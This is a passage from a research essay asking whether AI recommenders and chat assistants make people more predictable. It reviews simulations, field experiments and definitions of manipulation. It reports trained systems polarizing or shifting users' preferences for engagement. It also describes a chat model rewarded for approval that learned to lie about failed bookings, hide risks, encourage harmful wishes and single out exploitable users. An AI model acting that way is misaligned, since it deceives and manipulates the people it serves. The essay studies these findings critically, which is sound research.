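Her preferences also change. She expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in her current one, and her preferences tend to move to where such feeds would engage her more. A recommender can therefore move her preferences around the circle by choosing what she gets used to seeing.

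Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where a user's preferences lie. It peaks at 1 for preferences at 80 degrees and at 4 for preferences at 270 degrees. If a feed contained every direction equally, a user's average engagement would be about 0.45 at the first peak and 0.86 at the second. A recommender can therefore get nearly twice as much engagement from users at the second peak without recommending anything better.

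The users started at around 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak. A recommender trained to maximize engagement at the current step only (myopic training) earned a total engagement of 5.71, while one trained to maximize it over many steps (long-horizon training) earned 7.49. The long-horizon recommender drew users far from their initial preferences and gathered them in one region. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

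This is what we would expect if Russell's claim were right, but the experiment can't show that the claim is true of real people. Carroll and colleagues built the predictable regions into the simulation to demonstrate the incentive, so the result is no evidence that real users have such regions. They also acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. The experiment shows that a learner will exploit regions where people choose less randomly, provided such regions exist and recommendations can move people into them. The simulated users also had to pick something from every feed, so a recommender could not lose them by showing content they disliked. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

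This experiment rewarded the recommender for engagement, and predictability mattered because less random choices produced more engagement. If β had been the same everywhere, users would have been equally engaged in every region, and the recommender would have gained no reward by favoring one region over another.

### The "natural shift" baseline

Measuring engagement doesn't show whether a recommender satisfied a user's preferences or replaced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored how engaging each recommender's items would have been under the user's initial preferences, and under the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender. They call this second comparison the natural preference shift and offer it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

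They also trained penalized recommenders, whose reward was the sum of all three scores.

| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by naturally shifted preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

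The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest scores on both other measures. On average, its choices matched users' initial preferences no better than unrelated content would have.

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized version on the same sum they used to score it, so some increase was bound to happen. The more informative result is that users' preferences stayed closer both to where they began and to where they would have drifted naturally. But engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the unpenalized myopic recommender, so a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty.

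A real company would have to estimate preferences from what people click on. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from simulated records of feeds and choices, assuming the rule linking preferences to choices was known. When they used the network in place of the true users during training, the penalized recommender still reached a sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but made the unpenalized one look less harmful than it was, estimating its score under initial preferences at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08.

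In this model, the natural shift also makes users more predictable. With a random recommender, most users drifted towards the peak at 80 degrees, where people choose less randomly than in the surrounding area. No system gained from this drift, which happened because users' preferences tend to move to wherever they expect more engagement. A penalty based on this baseline allows that kind of narrowing and discourages other kinds.

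Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the baseline ignores which changes people want. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for them would help him, but it would also move him away from both his initial preferences and the way they would naturally drift. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system needs to learn people's preferences about their own preferences. They admit this might not be enough, since a recommender could change those too. Carroll and colleagues accept part of the criticism, since they describe their penalty as a cautious rule that will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

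### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that could raise its future clicks by polarizing people. Under the paper's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This covers any influence that training has made use of, whether or not it makes users more predictable and whether or not they would welcome it.

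In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made thirty recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on each of the other two kinds 10% of the time. When the recommender showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on articles from her own side rose, to a maximum of 75%. They based this rule, in simplified form, on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

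The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which few of them clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because the simulation gave it no way to polarize them. The strategy also carried over to kinds of users that were not included in training.

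A much simpler method earned about as many clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Tampering was therefore far from necessary for a good score, yet training repeatedly arrived at it. (The simpler method will also have polarized some users by accident, since about a third of its early recommendations came from the opposing side.)

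Ashton and Franklin cite this simulation to support the claim that a recommender can predict people better by making them more predictable. But the recommender was rewarded for clicks, and users were free not to click, so it gained by making them more likely to click. Whether this also makes a user more predictable depends on how likely she was to click before. If tampering raises her chance of clicking from 40% to 75%, the entropy of her response falls from 0.97 to 0.81 bits, and she becomes more predictable. If it raises another user's chance from 30% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.88 to 1 bit, and that user becomes less predictable, though the recommender still gains.

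### Feedback loops that narrow choice without an incentive

Myopic training removes the reward for changing people's future tastes, but their tastes may still narrow. Suppose each recommendation in the one-slot app moves 5% of the user's interest in the other two types to the type it shows. The myopically trained app recommends cooking on every visit because she is most likely to watch it now. After 22 visits, cooking makes up just over 80% of her interest.

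This narrowing depends on how she reacts to repetition. If it bored her, each cooking recommendation would move some of her interest to sport and news. The app would soon switch to one of those, and her tastes would stay mixed. An app trained over a long horizon could learn to speed up the narrowing if that increased its reward, but it could also learn to avoid boring her, so training only for the next click isn't always better for the user.

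Carroll and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 to 2020 as evidence that myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Their own myopic recommender also did this, moving users in the same direction as the long-horizon one. In both their simulation and the one-slot app, a record of people becoming more predictable would look much the same whether or not the system had gained from their predictability.

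### Training chat models for approval

A thumbs-up, unlike a click, expresses approval, and someone can approve of a reply without doing anything else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chat model learns from such ratings. They took a small safety-trained model, let it talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on those users' ratings. They did this in four settings, each designed so that harmful replies could earn approval.

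| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
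| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. In the therapy and political settings, the model earned approval by agreeing with users. In the booking setting, it benefited because users could not see what had happened. None of the four settings directly rewarded the model for making users predictable.

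The advice setting comes closest to Russell's concern because the model gained by changing what users did. They began unsure whether to take the risky action, and the model made them much more likely to take it. Someone who goes from undecided to nearly certain becomes more predictable. But the reward depended on users taking the risky action, and a user who reliably refused would have brought the model less reward despite being just as predictable.

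Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the users who would reward it for harm. In the therapy setting, they arranged for as few as 2% of users to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the vast majority. It recognized them from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not mention that they were gullible. The model adapted to existing differences between users and did not need to make them more alike or their behavior more regular. The air-hockey robot similarly learned to foresee its opponent's shots.

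Filtering the training data could shift the model from deceiving users to steering them. When another language model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Steering changes what users do, and it is harder for a filter to spot.

The training covered only one or two turns of conversation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the resulting models were no more harmful than those trained with short horizons. Their results therefore show what a reward for immediate approval can produce, but not whether a chat model trained over months of conversation would gradually reshape its users.

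### Rewards from real users

Since 2025, companies have published more about training on signals from real users. They report gains in those signals, which doesn't show that people became more predictable.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one, so the team first trained a model to predict which replies would. They added its prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a larger weight, and compared the resulting assistants on live traffic. The small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%.

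Training for Love reactions made the assistant's tone more cheerful. With the larger weight, it also started saying goodbye needlessly, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This reward was for warm approval, and it worked against engagement because an assistant that keeps saying goodbye gives people less reason to continue. It also made their reactions slightly less predictable. A 28% increase takes the rate of Love reactions from about 0.1% to 0.128%, which raises the entropy of a user's reaction from 0.011 to 0.014 bits per reply. The easiest prediction for such a rare reaction is that it won't happen, and after training that prediction was wrong slightly more often.

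In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose explicit goal was engagement. They developed fifteen versions of a model for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased both the breadth of engagement (how often people used the characters at all) and its depth (how much active users interacted with them). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

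Their main training signal was trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. They also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but only to select examples for the model to imitate. The reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so the model got no credit for how a reply might change the user later. Such a signal can also diverge from the engagement it is meant to measure. One version won an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, according to the model of annotators' preferences, but its depth of engagement was 2.9% lower than its predecessor's.

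Longer-term pressure could still enter through the developers' choices. Nie and colleagues tested every new version on live users for a week and switched to a different training method after it produced more engagement in such tests. Hudson's warning about keeping whichever forecasters score best applies here. A version that got people into the habit of returning would do well in a week-long test, even if each of its replies had been trained in isolation.

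Video recommenders provide a more direct example of training on behaviour. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning from a model of users' reactions with reinforcement learning from the reactions themselves. In live tests, using the model increased watch time by 0.54% and using real reactions increased it by 0.61%. The report prefers real reactions partly because they "directly reflect real user preferences", which makes the system less likely to exploit errors in a model. That is a good reason to trust them as a record of what people watched, but it doesn't answer Russell's objection, because a person whose preferences the system has changed also produces real reactions, and her watch time counts the same as anyone else's.

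## Have such systems made real people more predictable?

In 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff asked on an online forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He doubted that the recommenders of the time gained much from changing people's tastes. Readers replied with arguments, anecdotes and one lead from Facebook.

Ozzie Gooen replied that news organizations already change what their audiences want, and linked to stories of people transformed by watching Fox News. A recommender that leads people to such sources would change them too. Freitas-Groff answered that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and that any such effect probably required long exposure. A recommender could usually provide long exposure only by recommending many videos, and he thought the clicks on those videos would add far more to its reward than any later change in the viewer would.

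That answer is about why a recommender would show the videos, not how they affect the viewer. The viewer's tastes may narrow even if training rewards the system only for the next click, as in the example of the one-slot app. The commenter reallyeli suggested this kind of loop as a simpler explanation than Russell's. Sam Clarke replied that a system's intentions don't matter if changing people is a good way to score well in training. reallyeli guessed that training would produce the same system even if extreme content didn't make people more predictable, because the content would still get immediate clicks.

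The lead from Facebook was a paper on using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The method took later rewards into account, so it could in theory have rewarded the system for changing users. But the commenter who found the paper could not tell whether a method trained only for immediate reward would have done as well.

Freitas-Groff also proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender, keeping another group away from it, and then putting both groups in the same environment to see whether the first was easier to predict. He suspected the two groups would be equally predictable. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, and *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) notes that researchers have done very little work on how predictable the users of recommender systems are.

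Studies of real people have measured how varied their choices are, which option they pick, or what they think about a policy, rather than how predictable they are. A woman who listens to ten kinds of podcast on a fixed weekly schedule is easier to predict than one who picks between two kinds at random, even though her listening is more varied. A man who switches from opposing a policy to supporting it may hold his new view as firmly as the old one, and so be no more predictable than before.

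### A test on Amazon book ratings

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) is the study closest to Russell's claim. It tests an idea from Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, that companies competing to predict their customers will eventually find that the most reliable way to predict them is to shape them. If this were true of Amazon, its customers should have found it harder to change their tastes as its recommender improved.

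He used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019. For each period, it adds up a user's ratings of books in a category, such as thrillers, giving more weight to books that fit the category well. The user's normal range is two standard deviations either side of her recent average. She counts as having changed her preferences when her total goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of her totals in between. Someone who keeps rating thrillers for a long time during this change has a higher barrier than someone who stops quickly.

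The data covered about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018. Only about 51,000 users had rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way. Among them, after adjusting for how many books they had rated, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades.

This is weak evidence that the recommender was responsible. Rystrøm had data on ratings but not on recommendations, purchases or browsing, and he had no comparison group of customers without a recommender. Amazon also changed in many other ways over those twenty years, and the data include few observations from the early years. He acknowledges that his evidence is not conclusive.

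The measure also leaves out people who never changed their preferences, so if a recommender had kept someone's preferences fixed on thrillers, that person would not appear in the results. A slower exit suggests that a person's ratings were steadier from one period to the next, but Rystrøm did not test whether they were easier to predict.

People also form habits without a recommender. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* describes an analysis of electronic purchase records in which customers' choices of merchant were less predictable in the short run but highly regular over time. To show that a recommender made customers more regular, researchers therefore have to estimate how regular they would have been without it.

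### Does personalization narrow what people choose?

Randomized experiments deal with that problem by giving similar people different recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest, on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen offered each subscriber ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen based mainly on their music listening. The other saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

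The table shows how the personalized group differed from the other group. The entropy column measures how evenly a person's listening was spread over thirteen podcast categories, and includes only people who played at least one podcast.

| Where the person started the podcast | Podcasts played | Entropy of each person's listening | Differences between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the app | +28.9% | −11.5% | +6.0% |
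| On the home screen | +55.8% | −17.7% | +14.0% |
| Elsewhere in the app | +10.5% | −3.3% | No clear change |

Converted to bits, the overall fall was from about 0.89 to 0.79 per listener. This comparison is not purely causal, because personalization drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and his colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found a fall of about 0.1 bits. (One table in the paper prints the overall difference as a rise, but the text and the figures for separate parts of the app give a fall.)

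Some of the fall may come from the way entropy is measured. Someone who plays one podcast with a single category label has zero entropy, however broad her tastes are. The people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts when the suggestions were personalized, which alone would lower their entropy a little. Holtz and his colleagues also could not rule out that the personalized suggestions had fewer category labels. Because the app hid the suggestions as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, the experiment is better evidence about people's first choices than about the effects of years of personalization.

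The smaller fall elsewhere in the app is the best evidence that the suggestions changed what people looked for on their own. But listeners may just have been returning, through their library or search, to a podcast they had discovered on the home screen.

Narrower listening also doesn't make people easier for everyone to predict. Suppose four listeners each divide their time equally among four categories. If each then settles on a different category, the entropy of each person's listening falls from 2 bits to 0. A stranger who can't tell the listeners apart still faces 2 bits of uncertainty, and only a forecaster with data on each listener, such as a personalized recommender, does better. The last column of the table suggests that Spotify's listeners moved some way in this direction.

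Other field experiments have had mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite a study of online news by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalization narrowed people's reading even on parts of the site without it. They also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly increased it. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists more examples, including a system recommending recently viewed items that had no effect on individual variety, and a playlist study in which the variety of music people explored rose at first. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, observe that almost every paper on such effects seems to use different definitions.

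In observational studies, a change that would have happened anyway can easily be mistaken for an effect of the system. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues found that users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, saw slightly less varied content over time. Rystrøm notes that the narrowing was smaller among users who followed the recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers an explanation based on simulations, in which users drift towards similar items even without recommendations. The users who followed MovieLens's suggestions may also have been more adventurous from the start, so the comparison does not show that recommendations broadened anyone's tastes.

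A company may have a reason to keep its users' tastes broad. Holtz and his colleagues describe a study of Spotify by Anderson and others, who found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. People also listened more widely when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose for them. If variety helps keep people on the service, a system trained to increase subscriptions would benefit from more varied listening, even if one trained to get the next play benefited from less. But the study was observational, and people who enjoy music more may both listen more widely and be more willing to pay for it.

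Some researchers have studied TikTok with automated accounts. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, gave such accounts different interests and found that their feeds gradually became less diverse. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) finds that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and may not stay valid for long. It also suggests that the variety of recommended videos grew significantly over three years. Because the accounts' interests are fixed, these studies can measure what the platform shows but not whether it changes people's tastes.

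An experiment on another short-video platform shows how people's habits and a recommender can reinforce each other without anyone wanting them to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a campaign reminding people to go to sleep increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The recommender learned from the extra activity and changed what it showed, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The experiment measured how much people used the platform, so it doesn't show whether their late-night viewing became more regular.

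### Steering people's choices in the laboratory

The field studies do not show how much influence a system could have if its designers trained it specifically to steer people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this in three simple games. Training a system directly on people would have taken too long, so they first trained a neural network to imitate how people play. They then used reinforcement learning against this imitation to train a second system, the adversary, which went on to play against real people.

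In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it aimed to make people choose one particular square as often as possible. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

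The adversary achieved this mostly through timing. It placed rewards on the target square when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to notice them. In one simulation, the imitation player tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary learned to place a reward on the other square just after such a try.

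The adversary therefore relied on regularities that people already had, and it needed a good model of them. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered simulated human players to the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained against the simulated players.

Someone who chooses one square 70% of the time has at most 0.88 bits of entropy per choice, compared with at most 1 bit for an even split. But the study did not show that the adversary had reduced anyone's entropy by that much, because the 50% figure was not a measurement of how the same people chose without the adversary. People who choose each square equally often may also be highly predictable if they follow a pattern, such as alternating.

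In the second game, an adversary made people slightly less predictable. They had to press a key when they saw one kind of shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it was rewarded when people made mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That raises the entropy of whether a given response is wrong from about 0.18 to 0.21 bits. Because errors were less common than correct responses, the adversary gained by making people harder to predict.

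In each of the third game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, trained to maximize its own earnings, repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalize the two sides' total earnings, repaid more, and people increased their investments over the rounds. The same method can steer people towards outcomes that are good or bad for them.

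All three games were short, had few options and gave people little reason to resist. They show that a system can learn to steer real people from data on how others behave, but not that people remain more predictable after the game ends.

### Political views and chat assistants

Political attitudes are a natural place to look for lasting effects, since Russell's argument relied on the claim that people with extreme views are easier to predict. A randomized experiment on Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more emotional content and more hostility towards the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Yet they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. This exposure and users' reactions to it may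 be a first step towards more extreme and regular behaviour, but the experiment did not measure the later steps.

Researchers can choose which way a chat assistant tries to move people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed it to spend eight weeks covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The table compares each approach with its control group. Effects in standard deviations are measured relative to the usual spread of people's answers.

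| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| How much more people felt it was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics when exposure remained low. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the topic.

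The rarity of the arguments only partly explained their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did encounter them was about 0.07 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The effect also showed no clear sign of building up from week to week.

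The experiment weakens the case that an assistant could gradually reshape its users through occasional remarks, at least on one issue over eight weeks. It is less informative about an assistant that learns from its users, because this one followed a fixed instruction and got no reward for changing anyone. People exposed to covert persuasion were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using the assistant, though they did not use it noticeably less during the study. A reward for long-term engagement might therefore discourage covert persuasion.

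Open persuasion can be much stronger, and AI can be better at it than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had time to prepare.

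The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, and the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. This may also help explain why covert persuasion is weak. In the study by Velez and colleagues, sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

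The effect extended to real money but had mostly faded months later. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Among 2,782 people who rated the policies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A change that fades this much is unlikely to give a system much long-term benefit unless the system can keep repeating the conversation.

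Persuasion can also make people harder to predict. Among those who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Knowing only that someone started out opposed and then talked to the AI would leave almost one bit of uncertainty about whether she now supported the position. With the human persuaders, the uncertainty would be 0.80 to 0.92 bits. The AI was the most persuasive and left the most uncertainty because it changed the minds of about half the opponents. An AI that persuaded nearly all of them would leave very little.

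Russell's mechanism would more naturally work by making existing views firmer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this by instructing an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could increase it. Lower confidence would make people less predictable if it made them more likely to change their answers, but the study measured confidence rather than the consistency of later choices. It also doesn't rule out that years of selective exposure could make views firmer.

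### When people let an assistant decide

An assistant can also determine what someone does because she asks it to decide for her. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools that kept conversations private to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could give a user false beliefs, replace her moral judgments or lead her to act against her own values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. All three risks were more common in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

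One pattern resembles the example of the obedient person with the four buttons. Some users asked the assistant to write their romantic messages, often across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and seemed to send them with little or no change. The assistant gave them exact wording and emojis, and told them such things as how many hours to wait before replying. If a user sends whatever the assistant writes, the assistant can fully predict her message, although her messages may vary as much as ever and may surprise the person who receives them.

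Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or did afterwards. They did find that some users regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They did not compare these users with similar people who had no assistant, so the study can't show whether using one made anyone's behaviour more predictable.

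The study by Sharma and colleagues does suggest that rewarding AI systems for user approval could encourage this kind of reliance. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, and the increase may reflect changes in which users gave feedback or in how much people trusted AI.

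## When is making a person more predictable manipulation?

Even good evidence that a system had made people more predictable would not show that it had wronged them, because many ordinary things have the same effect. Suppose five women live in five different cities, each with a river and four bridges. Each used to pick a bridge at random on her drive home, and each now always takes the north bridge:

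- Anna promised a lift to a colleague who lives beside it.
- Beth's city closed its other three bridges to cars.
- Clara learned how traffic moves through her city and found that the north bridge is always quickest.
- Dora is addicted to gambling, and there is a casino by the north bridge.
- Emma thinks the other bridges are unsafe, because the owner of a petrol station by the north bridge spread a false rumour.

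In every case, the entropy of the driver's choice falls from 2 bits to 0. Few people would object to what happened to Anna or Clara, and Beth may only be annoyed. Most would be more troubled by Dora's and Emma's cases, though perhaps for different reasons.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to her judgment, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. In both cases she knows what is happening and makes the decision herself, whereas a manipulated person doesn't fully understand why she is acting as she is. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness, such as a lack of information, a strong emotion or a common bias, and they do this more effectively if they know the particular person's weaknesses. But Susser and colleagues treat only hiddenness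 as strictly necessary.

By this definition, the petrol-station owner manipulated Emma. Nobody manipulated Anna or Clara. Beth's case is closer to coercion, because the bridge closures were not hidden and they removed options.

The casino manipulated Dora if it secretly worked out when she was short of money and sent her offers on those days, but not if it only put up a bright sign. Susser and colleagues deny that such open temptation is manipulation. In their example, friends parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. If she can't resist, her friends have coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has been persuaded by bad reasons. Uber has told drivers who were about to stop work that they were close to an arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because it was neither hidden nor closely targeted, but they would worry if Uber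 secretly matched the figures to drivers' upcoming bills.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what has to be hidden for an influence to be manipulative. For example, must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology behind them? Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess roughly why the warnings are there and how they work. The influence would be hidden if the real reason was that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same test, a recommender isn't manipulative just because its users can't explain the algorithm. They assume it shows them things they may like, so its influence would be hidden if someone had designed it to change what they like.

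Manipulation in this sense can leave a person better off. In another example, a woman plans an evening of drinking that she agrees is a bad idea. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say her friends manipulated her, even though she made a better decision by her own standards.

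Others think that manipulation can happen in the open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but give guilt trips as an exception. Ashton and Franklin also hold that someone can manipulate you even if you know they are doing it and understand how. Susser and colleagues would answer that an open guilt trip, like the martinis, either coerces or persuades. That answer is least convincing for someone like Dora, who may drive past the casino on some evenings and stop on others. The temptation is not irresistible, but it seems wrong to say that reasons, even bad ones, persuaded her to stop.

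### Influence that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. They argue that people expect some causes of their behaviour to escape their notice but don't expect deliberate meddling. This requirement excludes many of the ways a trained system could make people more predictable. In the earlier example of a video app with one slot, training only for the next click narrowed the user's tastes to cooking, although nobody wanted that.

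Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are mainly concerned with cases where a system may manipulate people without its designers intending it. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but don't settle on one definition. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving manipulatively.

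Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does. They also describe a stricter definition by Ashton, based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The app trained for the next click did not foresee the change in its user's tastes, so it did not intend that change. An app trained for total hits over thirty visits might meet all four conditions, but only if it predicts how her tastes will change and has not just learned which recommendations lead to more hits. Carroll and colleagues note that such predictions are often implicit in a system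 and hard to access.

The law might not need to settle whether a system has intentions of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could treat the designer's intention as the system's, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. A company that knew about feedback loops might then be responsible for narrowing its users' tastes even if it didn't mean to. The paper also argues that small harms add up. Staying on a platform longer than you meant to may only keep you from doing the laundry, but over time it could take up years of your life.

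A definition that requires harm needs a standard for what counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. By that standard, the rumour does not harm Emma if her bridges are all equally fast. But they add that even helpful influence, such as registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, might be harmful because it overrides their autonomy or bypasses their deliberation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also regard the challenge to autonomy as a deeper harm than any economic loss. Requiring harm rules out very little if any loss of autonomy counts, but if only welfare counts, the friends who posted the articles about calories did not manipulate anyone.

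### What the person would want

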